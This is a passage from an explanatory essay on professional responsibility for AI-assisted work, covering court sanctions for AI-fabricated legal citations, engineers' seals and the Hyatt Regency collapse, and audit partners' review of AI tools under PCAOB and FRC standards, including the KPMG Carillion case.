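Hersh first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. She admitted using AI only when they asked her directly, and then said it had only helped her organise the brief. The judges did not believe her and ordered her to pay $2,500. They said she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility.

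Hersh's conduct bears on how much written assurances are worth. In June 2025, after a Texas judge had found her reckless in another case, she swore in a declaration that her firm had taken measures to reinforce professional standards, including discussions about diligence and candour. She filed the reply brief about three months later.

### Orders to certify that someone checked

Some courts have responded to fake citations by asking for another signed statement. In An v. Archblock (2025), a man representing himself cited false authorities in a motion before Vice Chancellor Will. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (2025) required him to attach a sworn statement to his later filings confirming that he had used AI, as Law360's *Vice Chancellor Warns Plaintiff Over AI-Generated Filings* reported. That November, a magistrate in the same court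 imposed a similar requirement on another self-represented plaintiff, according to a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray, although she saw no clear sign of hallucinations in his papers.

The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output for accuracy. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners sent comments. Many of them thought the rule unnecessary because existing rules already required accuracy, and the court dropped it. In 2026, however, a southern state changed its court rules to require verification in every filing that the authorities in it exist and are accurately cited, as the UNC Law Library notes.

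The main argument against certificates is that they create another record but don't make lawyers check their work. A lawyer's signature already certifies a reasonable inquiry. Someone who signs a motion without opening the cases can sign a certificate without opening them either, and before long the firm's software will insert the certificate automatically. Hersh filed a brief full of invented quotations despite her declaration about diligence.

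Supporters can reply that a signature covers everything in a motion, so it doesn't draw the lawyer's attention to any particular part. A specific statement about citations, just above the signature, reminds the lawyer to look them up while there is still time, which is the "stop-and-think" effect that the 1993 committee wanted. This argument is more persuasive for people without lawyers, who account for most of the known cases and may never have heard of Rule 11.

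A certificate can also change the legal position of someone who signs it falsely. Cranford did not know that the cases in his motions were fake, so it was unclear whether Alabama's ethics rule against knowing falsehoods applied to him. If he had falsely certified that he had opened every case, he would have known he was lying about his own conduct. The court could have punished that lie without deciding how reckless he had been about Reeves's research.

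A certificate works only if it describes a check, as the Upper Tribunal's form does, and not merely the use of AI. A list of authorities with the initials of whoever read each one would be better, because it takes some effort to fake and a judge can ask that person what the case was about. None of this proves that certificates reduce errors, but a court could test that fairly easily by requiring them from a random half of its lawyers and comparing the citations in the two groups.

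### The range of sanctions

Penalties for AI errors vary widely. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a creditor's lawyer used false quotations and citations. The majority only reminded counsel to take care, but Judge Hamilton dissented and would have imposed sanctions. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that, in a harsher case, a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the problem.

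| Case | What the lawyers did | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Creditor's appeal | Used false quotations and citations | A reminder to take care |
| Versant | Filed a false citation, then promptly accepted responsibility | $500 to $1,000 |
| Fletcher | Filed 21 errors and gave evasive answers | $2,500 |
| Mata | Defended seven invented cases | $5,000 |
| Lacey | Filed false statements of law generated by AI | $31,100 in the other side's fees and costs |
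| New York case | Filed false citations and gave opponents the "runaround" over payment | Loss of the case and nearly $39,000 |
| Johnson | Filed five bad citations despite repeated warnings | Public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the bar |

Candour seems to affect the sanction more than the number of errors does. Lawyers who admit the mistake at once usually pay $1,000 to $3,000, and those who invent an explanation receive heavier sanctions. The two largest sums mostly reflect what the other side spent, so they are a poor measure of blame. The sanction in Johnson may be the most damaging for an established lawyer, because every current client and judge receives a copy of the reprimand. But a representative of Alabama's attorney general told Manasco at the hearing that Lunsford remained the office's counsel of choice.

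### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, has kept a public database since April 2025 of decisions in which courts dealt with hallucinated material. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, about two thirds of them American. Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company, counted 1,492 US cases among the 2,184 listed in mid-October. Charlotin finds American decisions more easily because US court information is more accessible, so the high US share is weak evidence that American lawyers are more careless.

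Manasco wrote that if fines and embarrassment worked as deterrents, "there would not be so many cases to cite." This inference is weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the fines.

The count is roughly the product of three numbers:

cases = N × e × d

The number of cases in which a court writes about a fabrication is N × e × d, where N is the number of filings written with AI, e is the share that still contain a fabrication when filed, and d is the chance that someone notices and the court writes about it. Suppose N is 100,000, e is 1% and d is 20%, which gives 200 cases. If N rises to 400,000 a few years later, d stays the same, and fear of sanctions leads lawyers to halve e to 0.5%, the count doubles to 400 even though the sanctions have made each filing less likely to contain a fabrication.

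In 2026 the count began to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The Fifth Circuit had said in February that the problem was getting worse, which was reasonable at the time. A falling count is no easier to interpret than a rising one. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, which would lower e even if nobody checked more carefully. Errors may also be getting harder to spot, which would lower d. A false quotation from a real case, like those in Fletcher, takes longer to find than a case that does not exist.

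Part of the fall may also reflect a delay in adding cases to the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the whole database at 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then. He will presumably add more decisions from the latest quarters too.

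The database shows that the problem persists among lawyers despite heavy publicity and thousands of dollars in fines. Lawyers who don't appear in it may have been checking their citations or may just have had better software, and the database can't distinguish the two. Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose, so the overall total is an especially poor guide to whether professional discipline works.

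An audit like Morgan Lewis's would be more informative. Finding no fabrications in 2,400 citations suggests a true rate below about 1 in 800 in similar filings, although the estimate is less certain because fake citations tend to appear together. A court could measure e directly by tracing every citation in a random sample of filings each year, and could then see whether e fell after a widely reported sanction.

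## The engineer's seal: the Hyatt Regency collapse and AI-drafted designs

Under Rule 11, a lawyer can file a colleague's brief after checking it properly, but an American engineer who seals a stranger's design may break the law even if they checked it, because the seal certifies that the engineer controlled the work while it was being done.

### What the seal certifies

Each state licenses its own engineers. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), an association of the state licensing boards, publishes a model law and model rules for states to adopt or adapt. The model rules, as quoted by the construction industry body CSI (2024), require engineers to seal, sign and date the final drawings, reports and calculations they give to a client or public agency. The seal certifies that the work was "done by the licensee or under the responsible charge of the licensee".

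The model law defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, takes a demanding view of this in *Responsible Charge* (2017), which describes an engineer actively engaged "from conception to completion".

States set the detailed rules. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) explained that its updated rule no longer uses the word "employee" and now requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge and control of the work. The rule is therefore easier to apply to software, which is not an employee.

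NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes a proposal to define the seal as representing that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document". The stated purpose is to clarify the language, but an engineer facing a complaint might still argue that controlling a document requires less than supervising the work behind it.

### Why plan stamping is an offence

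Plan stamping means sealing work that one neither did nor supervised. Suppose a contractor draws a warehouse roof and pays an engineer $500 to seal it. The engineer looks through the drawings for twenty minutes and seals them, and the roof turns out to be sound. The engineer has still violated North Carolina's rule. At the time of the Hyatt case, Missouri law made plan stamping a misdemeanour.

An engineer's seal can be false even if the roof is sound. Building officials and clients rely on the seal because they can't redo the design themselves. Much of the work that makes a roof safe happens before there is a drawing to review, when someone decides how much snow to allow for and asks what the owner will put on the roof. An engineer who sees only the finished drawings can confirm that the beams suit the assumed load without learning that the owner plans to add four air-conditioning units.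 If licensing boards acted only after a collapse, they would excuse engineers who sealed designs without adequate review but had been lucky so far.

Record drawings, which show what a builder is believed to have built, are a narrow exception. NCEES warns in its *Policy Manual* (2025) that sealing them may break state law, but accepts that an engineer sometimes has to. It recommends that the engineer add a caveat, listing the sources and stating that nobody can guarantee the accuracy. The same caveat would make little sense on an AI-generated design, because a builder will follow that drawing.

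### One rod or two

On 17 July 1981 two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals decision in the engineers' disciplinary case, describes in detail how they came to approve the design.

The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor walkway. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the atrium roof down through both walkways, and each walkway rested on the rods at its own connections. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, had trouble making this design and proposed two sets of rods instead. The first would run from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway, and the second would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

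The change looks harmless because the roof holds the same total weight either way. But imagine two people hanging from one rope, each gripping it with their own hands. If the lower one lets go and grabs the upper one's ankles, the rope carries no more than before, while the upper person's grip has to hold two bodies. The walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds. Assuming that the two weighed the same and that the rods shared the load evenly, the figures without any people on them are roughly these:

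| | One set of rods | Two sets of rods |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each rod at the roof | 23,700 lb | 23,700 lb |
| Weight on each fourth-floor connection | 11,800 lb | 23,700 lb |
| Weight on each second-floor connection | 11,800 lb | 11,800 lb |
| Strength of the fourth-floor connection, as a share of what the building code required | 60% | 31% |

The percentages come from the National Bureau of Standards, the federal agency that investigated. Doubling the load explains almost all of the fall from 60% to 31%. But the connection was already much too weak before the rod change, so a reviewer who only rejected Havens's proposal would still have left the hotel with walkways that broke the code. Codes include a margin of safety, which is presumably why the walkways that were built stood for about a year.

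### How the engineers approved it

Daniel Duncan was the project engineer at G.C.E., the structural engineering firm. He was supervised by its president, Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the connections. But his drawings made them look finished and left out load figures that Havens would have needed, so Havens assumed G.C.E. had designed them. In effect, nobody had designed the connections that would hold up both walkways.

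When Havens proposed the second set of rods, Duncan approved the change without doing the necessary calculations and assured an architect that it was structurally sound. Havens then prepared the shop drawings, which show how to make and assemble the steel, and sent them to G.C.E. for review. A technician there checked the sizes and materials against the design drawings and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan replied that the two-rod arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept".

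The technician had asked the right question, but to answer it someone had to work out the load on each connection, not just compare one set of drawings with another. G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these, but Duncan didn't do one or even sketch how the parts fitted together. He and Gillum approved the shop drawings. The court did not find that Gillum had also sealed them, but under Missouri law, his seal on any of the project's plans made him responsible for the whole engineering project unless he expressly disclaimed particular documents.

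G.C.E. had another chance to find the problem during construction, when the atrium roof collapsed because of poor workmanship. The owner and architect asked the firm to check the design of the entire atrium for an extra fee, and Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel personally. The firm then reported that it had checked the walkways and "found them to be satisfactory", although it had checked only the roof steel. A later reader of the file would have found a written assurance from qualified engineers about the part that failed.

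### The fabricator's job, by custom

After a 27-day hearing, a state commission found Duncan and Gillum grossly negligent, and the licensing board revoked their licences and the firm's. On appeal, the engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed connections like these, so they were not to blame for Havens's errors. Gillum had testified that he had no authority over Havens's staff and therefore couldn't accept responsibility for their drawings.

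The argument had some merit. Havens employed engineers who could have designed the connections, and the commission accepted that a structural engineer could delegate that task by saying so clearly on the drawings, but Duncan's drawings had not done this. Even under the custom, the structural engineer remained responsible for whether the design was adequate.

The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected the defence on a broader ground. It held that state law made the engineer responsible, that custom could not override the law, and that evidence about what other engineers did was "simply irrelevant". The legislature had exempted fabricators' employees from licensing, but the court found it inconceivable that legislators had also meant to let licensed engineers pass their decisions to people the board could not discipline. The legislature could permit that arrangement if it was desirable.

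This test is stricter than the one for Abarca at TSB, who could have relied on a supplier's assurance with good enough grounds. An engineer can let a fabricator do the calculations but remains responsible for them, even with good grounds for trusting the fabricator. By the same reasoning, an engineer would still be responsible for an AI tool's work even if everyone in the profession trusted that tool.

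Missouri did not discipline engineers for every mistake, however. The commission defined gross negligence as conduct showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty", and the court looked at the engineers' conduct as a whole. An engineer who worked through the connection carefully and made one arithmetic error would have been in a much better position than Duncan. The court also held that the care required is directly proportional to the potential for harm, which is close to Hand's reasoning about the barge. At the Hyatt, if a single connection failed, a walkway could fall onto the busiest part of the hotel.

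The engineers also argued that their failure to specify high-strength steel for the rods had not caused the collapse. The court replied that they could be disciplined "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred". They had breached their duty by the time the builders, with the engineers' approval, put the defective design into the hotel. But the court reversed one finding, about Gillum's conduct over the atrium check, because the board had never charged him with it.

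### Engineer A's report and drawings

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a Board of Ethical Review that publishes advisory opinions on how NSPE's code of ethics applies to particular situations. NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) announced the board's first opinion devoted to current AI tools, Case 24-2, along with other new cases in September 2025.

The NSPE case *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concerns Engineer A, an environmental engineer whose mentor used to review drafts but has retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant, along with plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure at a site that Engineer A has observed for over a year. Engineer A puts the client's information into AI software, which drafts the report and the designs. Engineer A has never used the drafting tool.

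Engineer A reviewed the report thoroughly, checking key facts against journal articles and searching for phrases the software might have copied. The board found this review adequate and thought it much like the check an engineer would give an intern's draft. But it called the work only partly ethical because Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had not cited the technical sources.

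Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required. The board concluded that Engineer A had not maintained responsible charge and had acted unethically by sealing the plans.

More review time alone might not have been enough to correct the plans. Tracing facts to their sources worked for the report, but it would not reveal a safety feature missing from the plans or the lawsuit left out of the haulage memo. To find the omission, Engineer A had to start with the regulations and list what the plans should contain.

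The board reasonably treated the errors as a sign of insufficient review. But if the software had happened to include every safety feature, the same quick look would have been just as inadequate, though the client would probably have been satisfied.

The opinion also quotes NSPE's definition of responsible charge, under which reviewing documents after someone has prepared them, without involvement in their development, is not enough. Read literally, that casts doubt on the report as well, since the software wrote the first draft. Engineer A knew the site, chose the inputs and refined the prompts, which could count as involvement, but Engineer A supplied the inputs for the plans too. The board seems to have decided the case on how thoroughly Engineer A reviewed each document, even though the definition it quotes requires more than review.

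### What the boards added in 2025 and 2026

NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) reported that delegates from the state boards adopted a position statement on AI in August 2025. The statement requires engineers to perform "independent checks" on AI output before using it, and bars them from using AI to practise outside their competence. They should also document the methods, data sources and assumptions. The statement doesn't define "independent", but asking the same model to confirm its own calculations can hardly qualify.

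In January 2026 the Idaho licensing board sent engineers a guidance statement, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting a national increase in AI-generated plans and technical analyses. The board added that Idaho had not adopted the statement into its law or rules. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as a tool that existing rules do not ban.

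North Carolina has gone further. The state board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expressly cover AI that produces a final product. The engineer must exercise direct control, oversee all input data, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer must also keep records of the inputs, outputs and validation.

Those records matter more for an engineer in North Carolina than for a British bank manager, whose misconduct the PRA has to prove. According to ethics training slides from NCDOT (2026), the state's transport department, engineers bear the burden of demonstrating responsible charge. Software can automatically save every prompt and drawing, but that wouldn't show that anyone understood the design. The engineer's own calculations are better evidence. Duncan testified that he had calculated whether part of the connection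 could resist the forces on it, but G.C.E.'s files contained no such calculation, and the court thought it reasonable to infer that he had not done the necessary work.

### Can anyone take charge of a design generated whole?

Suppose an engineer enters a site, a span and a budget, and an AI system returns complete drawings and calculations for a footbridge. Under NSPE's definition, the engineer cannot seal them, however carefully they review them, because they took no part in developing the design. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) says that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement or be accountable. The statement leaves open whether the engineer can exercise that judgement once the drawings exist.

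California's wording is more permissive. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge*, the engineer in charge "makes or reviews and approves" the engineering decisions. An engineer could therefore argue that a real review of every decision is enough, but the decisions can be hard to find. A drawing of the footbridge shows a beam's thickness, but it may not show what crowd size the system used in its design or which type of foundation it rejected.

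North Carolina's guidelines also seem to allow the engineer to seal the footbridge, provided that the engineer could reproduce it. This probably means being able to derive the loads and show that each part is strong enough, rather than arriving at the identical bridge, since two good engineers would design different ones. But being able to do the calculations is no protection if nobody does them. Duncan was a practising structural engineer, and he failed to do them.

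The Washington Administrative Code (*WAC 196-23*) requires engineers who review another licensed professional's work to review it fully and, if a report is required, to seal that report and any supporting calculations. This represents the review honestly because the seal covers only what the reviewer did. The approach works when another professional is responsible for the original design, but the footbridge would have a sealed review and no engineer in charge of the bridge.

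NSPE has also proposed holding people who develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to the standards of professional licensure. That would make someone accountable for the quality of the tool. But the developer of a bridge-design system would know nothing about the soil under a particular footbridge, so the project would still need an engineer.

The best argument for NSPE's strict position is that reviewing finished drawings is hard to distinguish from plan stamping. In both cases an engineer receives a complete design, looks at it and applies a seal, and only the engineer knows how carefully they checked it. The Georgia Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors Board's *2025 NCEES Annual Meeting Recap* (2025) records that delegates discussed both AI-generated work and unlicensed people selling engineering services through sites such as Fiverr. These problems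 are connected, because a seller with no training can now generate a tidy set of drawings and needs only an engineer willing to seal them.

However, a ban on sealing generated designs would be easy to evade and might forbid good work. An engineer who sets the loads and limits, asks the system for ten footbridges, rejects nine and recalculates the last from scratch probably knows it better than many supervisors know a junior's design. That engineer has made the important decisions, even though the system produced the drawings. NSPE's own opinion is consistent with this view, since it calls for the engineer to set constraints for the AI, challenge its recommendations and understand the result before accepting it.

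This is practical for a small structure. The Hyatt's fourth-floor walkway had six similar connections, so one careful calculation would have covered most of the work, and a few hours of an engineer's time is easily justified when lives are at risk. A tower with 4,000 different connections is harder to check. The engineer could run them all through conventional analysis software that doesn't depend on the AI's calculations, then check by hand those whose failure would bring down everything else. Neither NCEES nor North Carolina specifies how much of such a design the engineer must recalculate personally. Until a board does, an engineer who can't explain how the loads reach the ground should not seal the design.

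## The audit partner's signature: reviewing AI-assisted audit work

Auditing standards specify several things that the engineering boards leave open: what the partner in charge must review personally, when that review must be finished, and what the file must show, years later, to someone who wasn't involved in the audit.

Auditors need such explicit rules because hardly anyone can see their work. Investors see little more than the auditor's opinion that a company's accounts are fair, and a wrong opinion may do no visible harm for years. Regulators therefore inspect the audit file, which helps them only if it shows what the audit team did. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, to make auditors keep records for at least seven years in enough detail to support their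 conclusions.

### What the partner has to review

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the American standard on supervision, the engagement partner leads the audit and is responsible for all of it, even when managers help supervise. Supervisors must review whether staff did the work and documented it, whether it achieved its objective, and whether the results support the conclusions. The partner must personally review enough of the file, though not every page, to determine that the significant judgements were appropriate and that the evidence supports the opinion. These reviews must be done before the firm releases its report.

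British auditors follow a version of the international standards, in which ISA 220 covers the partner's duty to direct, supervise and review. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, confirmed in 2026 that the firm and the engagement partner remain fully responsible for audit quality when a team uses AI. British accountancy bodies take the same view of individual accountants in a joint statement, according to ACCA's *AI related risks in audit*.

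AS 1201 ties the amount of supervision to the risk of error and to each team member's knowledge, skill and ability. It also calls for staff to bring significant problems to a supervisor. AI tools are poorly suited to this because, although designers can instruct them to refer doubtful cases to a person, they will not refer a mistake they present as a confident answer.

### Why unrecorded work is hard to prove

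The PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires a file from which an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit can understand what the team did, found and concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. If an inspector later finds a gap, the auditor must produce persuasive other evidence that the work was done, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. Unlike a bank manager facing the PRA, an auditor with no documentation has to prove diligence. ISA 230, the international equivalent, uses the same experienced-auditor test.

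The board's original draft went further, according to the background notes to *AS 1215*. It borrowed from Californian law a presumption that undocumented work had not been done. Commenters worried about the effect on court cases, so the board dropped the presumption but kept the demand for evidence. It added that a signed-off list of audit steps should generally not be the only proof that someone carried them out. A sign-off alone was therefore generally not enough evidence of review long before anyone used a language model on an audit.

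### Ten thousand contracts, 150 of them flagged

Suppose a company has 10,000 customer contracts, and its auditors must check that it recorded the revenue from them correctly. Reading every contract at half an hour each would take them 5,000 hours. An AI tool reads all the contracts and flags 150 as risky.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes an example of a tool much like this one. A language model first extracts terms that may indicate risk, such as refunds, bonuses or an unusually long contract. Separate prompts then evaluate the terms that need judgement, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer gradually. A calculator combines the results into a risk score, and the auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold. The FRC's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026),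 called the guidance the first from any audit regulator.

For each of the 150 flagged contracts, the partner must be able to show why the tool selected it, what the team did about it and what the team concluded. In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to cover what it calls technology-assisted analysis, and the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) sets out the reasoning. Auditors must determine whether flagged items, individually or together, indicate a misstatement in the accounts or a weakness in the company's controls. They may sometimes investigate similar items as a group. If 90 of the contracts share one refund clause, the team can work out how the company should account for that clause, then test whether it did. If the other 60 have unrelated oddities, the team would need to examine each one separately.

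The other 9,850 contracts are harder to deal with. When auditors pick out specific items for testing, the amended American standard requires them to determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the rest contain a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to investors. If there is, they must do further work on those items. The FRC expects the team to ask whether the tool's results fit the team's understanding of the company and to watch for signs that the tool has missed something, but it does not expect anyone to check the tool's sorting contract by contract.

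An example in the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) shows how checking flagged items can reveal errors in unflagged ones. A tool that looks for unusual journals (entries in a company's ledger) flags several because their values are uncommon for entries with the same description. The team finds that these values are correct, which suggests that the unflagged entries may be the odd ones. It examines those too and finds that they are genuine transactions recorded with the wrong descriptions. A reviewer who had only cleared each flagged journal would have missed this.

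Staying alert may not be enough if the tool fails silently on one type of contract. A random sample of the unflagged contracts is a more direct check. Suppose that each faulty contract overstates revenue by £10,000, and that a total error of £2 million would be material. If the team reads a sample and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that the true number is no higher than this:

| Unflagged contracts read | Faulty contracts that could remain | Possible overstatement |
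|---|---|---|
| 60 | About 480 | £4.8 million |
| 150 | About 190 | £1.9 million |
| 300 | About 100 | £1.0 million |

Checking sixty contracts and finding no errors would give the partner too little assurance if this were the only evidence about the rest. Checking three hundred would take about 150 hours. Neither regulator requires a random sample. Other work, such as matching revenue to customers' payments, may cover part of the risk.

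Without the tool, auditors would probably have picked a few dozen contracts and left more than 9,900 unread. The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from an AI tool if the audit as a whole becomes more reliable. But it warns that a procedure covering every item can be less conclusive about each one than traditional testing, so the fact that the tool read all 10,000 contracts can be mistaken for proof. The PCAOB declined to say whether an analysis that covers a whole population and flags nothing is enough evidence on its own, because the answer depends on the circumstances.

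### What the partner must know about the tool

Because nobody rechecks the sorting, the partner's confidence in the unflagged contracts depends heavily on how the tool did in testing. Say the team finds that 120 of the 150 flagged contracts really are risky. The same result could come from a tool that catches 90% of risky contracts, and so missed about 13 of 133, or from one that catches only 60%, and so missed 80 of 200.

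A rate of 90% on standard software contracts may not hold for machinery leases that a company's own sales staff wrote. The FRC says testing should cover different sectors and terminology, as well as deliberately ambiguous cases, so a partner should ask whether the testing covered contracts like the company's.

The FRC lets firms keep most of this evidence centrally, which saves every team from writing the same description. The audit file records that the team used AI, why the tool was suitable, which contracts it selected, what indicators it found and what the team tested. The file should also identify the tool's version, unless controls prevent staff from using any but the latest approved one. A partner could easily treat central approval as sufficient, but it shows only that the firm thought the tool good enough for a type of work, and the partner still has to decide whether this audit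 is that type of work.

Testing the tool won't reveal a contract that it never received. If a salesperson promised a customer a refund in a side letter and kept the letter in their email, the tool would give the main contract a low risk score. The audit team therefore has to have people who know the business check that the company handed over complete and accurate data.

American rules give less guidance on the tool itself. The PCAOB's amendments do not specifically address AI or whether a tool is appropriate. QC 1000, a separate quality control standard, covers firms' technology, but the PCAOB (2025) postponed its effective date by a year to 15 December 2026.

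How much a person must read also depends on the task. In another FRC example, an AI tool summarises board minutes, which are short enough to read in full, unlike 10,000 contracts. The hypothetical firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes because it doubts that current models are consistent enough for the auditor to rely on the summaries alone.

### Whether firms know that the tools help

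The FRC's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) examined how the six largest British audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor automated tools. The FRC asked the firms for policies and evidence in April 2024, met each one that summer and looked at a small sample of tools.

Most firms had well-established processes for approving a tool before teams used it. All of them tested whether tools worked as intended. But only two wrote a tool's limitations into the approval template, and some older tools had never been through formal approval. The firms acknowledged that their processes might not address the added risks of AI, and were planning changes.

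No firm formally monitored the effect of its tools on audit quality. The firms mainly counted how many teams used the most popular tools, typically to manage software licences. One firm reported usage against targets, which could encourage teams to use a tool whether or not it helped. These findings describe 2024, when the firms had limited generative AI to aids such as chatbots, so the firms may well measure more now.

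The missing evidence matters to a partner because a tool can work as designed and still make audits worse. If it saves a team 200 hours, the firm might use that time for difficult estimates or cut it from the budget. Staff who trust the tool may also read the remaining contracts less carefully. A firm could measure the tool's effect by having experienced auditors reread a few hundred contracts from finished audits, some done with the tool and some without, and comparing the errors missed in each group.

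### Records made for the inspectors

The KPMG case shows what can happen when auditors care more about how a file looks than about what it records. When FRC inspectors reviewed KPMG's audits of the 2014 accounts of Regenersis, an outsourcing business, and the 2016 accounts of Carillion, the construction group, KPMG staff created documents for the inspection and passed them off as part of the original audit work.

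The Carillion documents included minutes of year-end meetings and a paper on how the team selected construction contracts for testing. The partner in the AI example needs the same kind of record. According to the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022), an independent tribunal found misconduct by five people after a five-week hearing. The penalties were for misleading the inspectors, and the complaint did not allege misconduct in the audits themselves.

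| Respondent | Main findings | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Admitted liability for the individuals' acts | £20 million fine, reduced to £14.4 million, a severe reprimand and an independent review |
| Peter Meehan, partner on Carillion | Dishonest over the minutes and lacked integrity over the contracts paper | £250,000 fine and 10 years' exclusion from the profession's institute |
| Alistair Wright, senior manager | Dishonest over the minutes and a Regenersis paper | £45,000 and 8 years |
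| Adam Bennett, senior manager | Dishonest over the minutes and the Regenersis paper, and lacked integrity over the contracts paper | £40,000 and 8 years |
| Richard Kitchen, senior manager | Dishonest over the minutes and the contracts paper | £30,000 and 7 years |
| Pratik Paw, junior auditor | Lacked integrity in creating false minutes on instruction, but was not dishonest | Severe reprimand |

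A sixth auditor, Stuart Smith, had already settled, accepting a £150,000 fine and a three-year ban, as Scottish Construction Now's *KPMG fined £14.4m for misleading regulators over Carillion audit* reported. KPMG also agreed to pay £3.95 million towards costs. The firm had reported the problem itself, and the FRC's *Disciplinary Tribunal Report following sanctions against KPMG LLP and others* (2022) records that the tribunal called its response impressive.

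The fines on individuals were well below what the FRC had sought, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The exclusions of seven to ten years probably hurt them more than the fines. Paw's case is a warning to juniors, because following a manager's instruction without question was no defence.

Documenting audit work late is not misconduct in itself. AS 1215 allows additions to a file after the audit report if they show the date, the author and the reason. A team that had selected its contracts sensibly but never explained how could therefore add the explanation later and label it as late. But labelling an addition honestly doesn't make up for work that nobody did, and the tribunal found that Kitchen's paper falsely stated that certain audit work had taken place.

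### Discipline and substitute

The best argument for strict documentation is that it exposes gaps while the team can still fill them. An auditor who must write down why the 9,850 unflagged contracts are safe may realise that they don't know. AS 1215 also requires the file to include information that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant issue, so a team can't keep only the evidence that supports its conclusion. A reviewer can reopen any contract the file identifies. The PCAOB adds that staff move on between audits and spoken accounts of old work can be inaccurate.

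Auditors told the board in 2004 that stricter rules would increase the volume of documentation but not its quality. The FRC now makes a similar point, warning that too much documentation takes time away from work that would improve the audit. Spending an extra ten minutes describing each of the 150 flagged contracts would take 25 hours, enough time to read another 50 unflagged contracts. The FRC accepts that a team may need to record less about an AI research tool when the team has traced all of the tool's output to the cited sources. This is sensible because the check makes the tool's general reliability less important.

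Generative AI also weakens the audit file as evidence. A specific note about a contract used to be fairly good proof that someone had read the contract. A language model can now produce 150 specific notes in minutes, each with the right clause number, and a tired reviewer can initial them all. The FRC's 2025 guidance says firms may not have to record their use of tools that only draft working papers, so an inspector might not know a model wrote the notes.

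Inspectors can test the reviewer as well as the file. They could choose five contracts, ask the person who signed them off what was unusual about each, and compare the answers with the contracts. Someone who did the review should usually be able to explain it with the contract open. Firms could do the same before the partner signs, while there is still time to do more work if the answers are poor.

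### A refund instead of a sanction

In 2025 Deloitte Australia partly refunded the Australian government for a report that contained AI errors. The report was consulting work, so it required no statutory sign-off. As the paying client, the government could ask for its money back, but no engagement partner had a legal duty to review the evidence before the report's release.

A refund is a reasonable remedy when the client is the main victim, but a refunded audit fee would go to the company, and the people who lose money on false accounts are often its shareholders and lenders. They also can't check the evidence themselves, because audit files are private. Any reader of a published consulting report can search for a reference and discover that it doesn't exist, but an inspector may be the only person outside the firm who ever sees an invented contract term in an audit file.

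Some work can do without a responsible reviewer if readers know it hasn't had one. The FRC used AI to convert its 2026 guidance from PDF to a web page. It attached a notice that no human had verified the result and that readers should use the PDF as the official version, but an audit partner can't attach such a notice to an audit opinion.

No regulator appears to have published a penalty in 2025 or 2026 against an auditor for failing to check AI work. Regulators inspect finished audits, so cases would lag behind the use of the tools. The PCAOB's amendments apply only to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, so most of the first full-year audits under them will finish in 2027. Existing standards still largely govern AI audit tools in the United States, according to CalCPA, a Californian accountancy body. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI,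 Fraud Risks* (2026) reported in May that investors, auditors and lawmakers wanted the PCAOB to put AI near the top of its agenda.

A regulator could bring the first case under existing rules. If a partner's file showed 150 cleared contracts and no reasoning about the other 9,850, an inspector could say that the evidence did not support the opinion.

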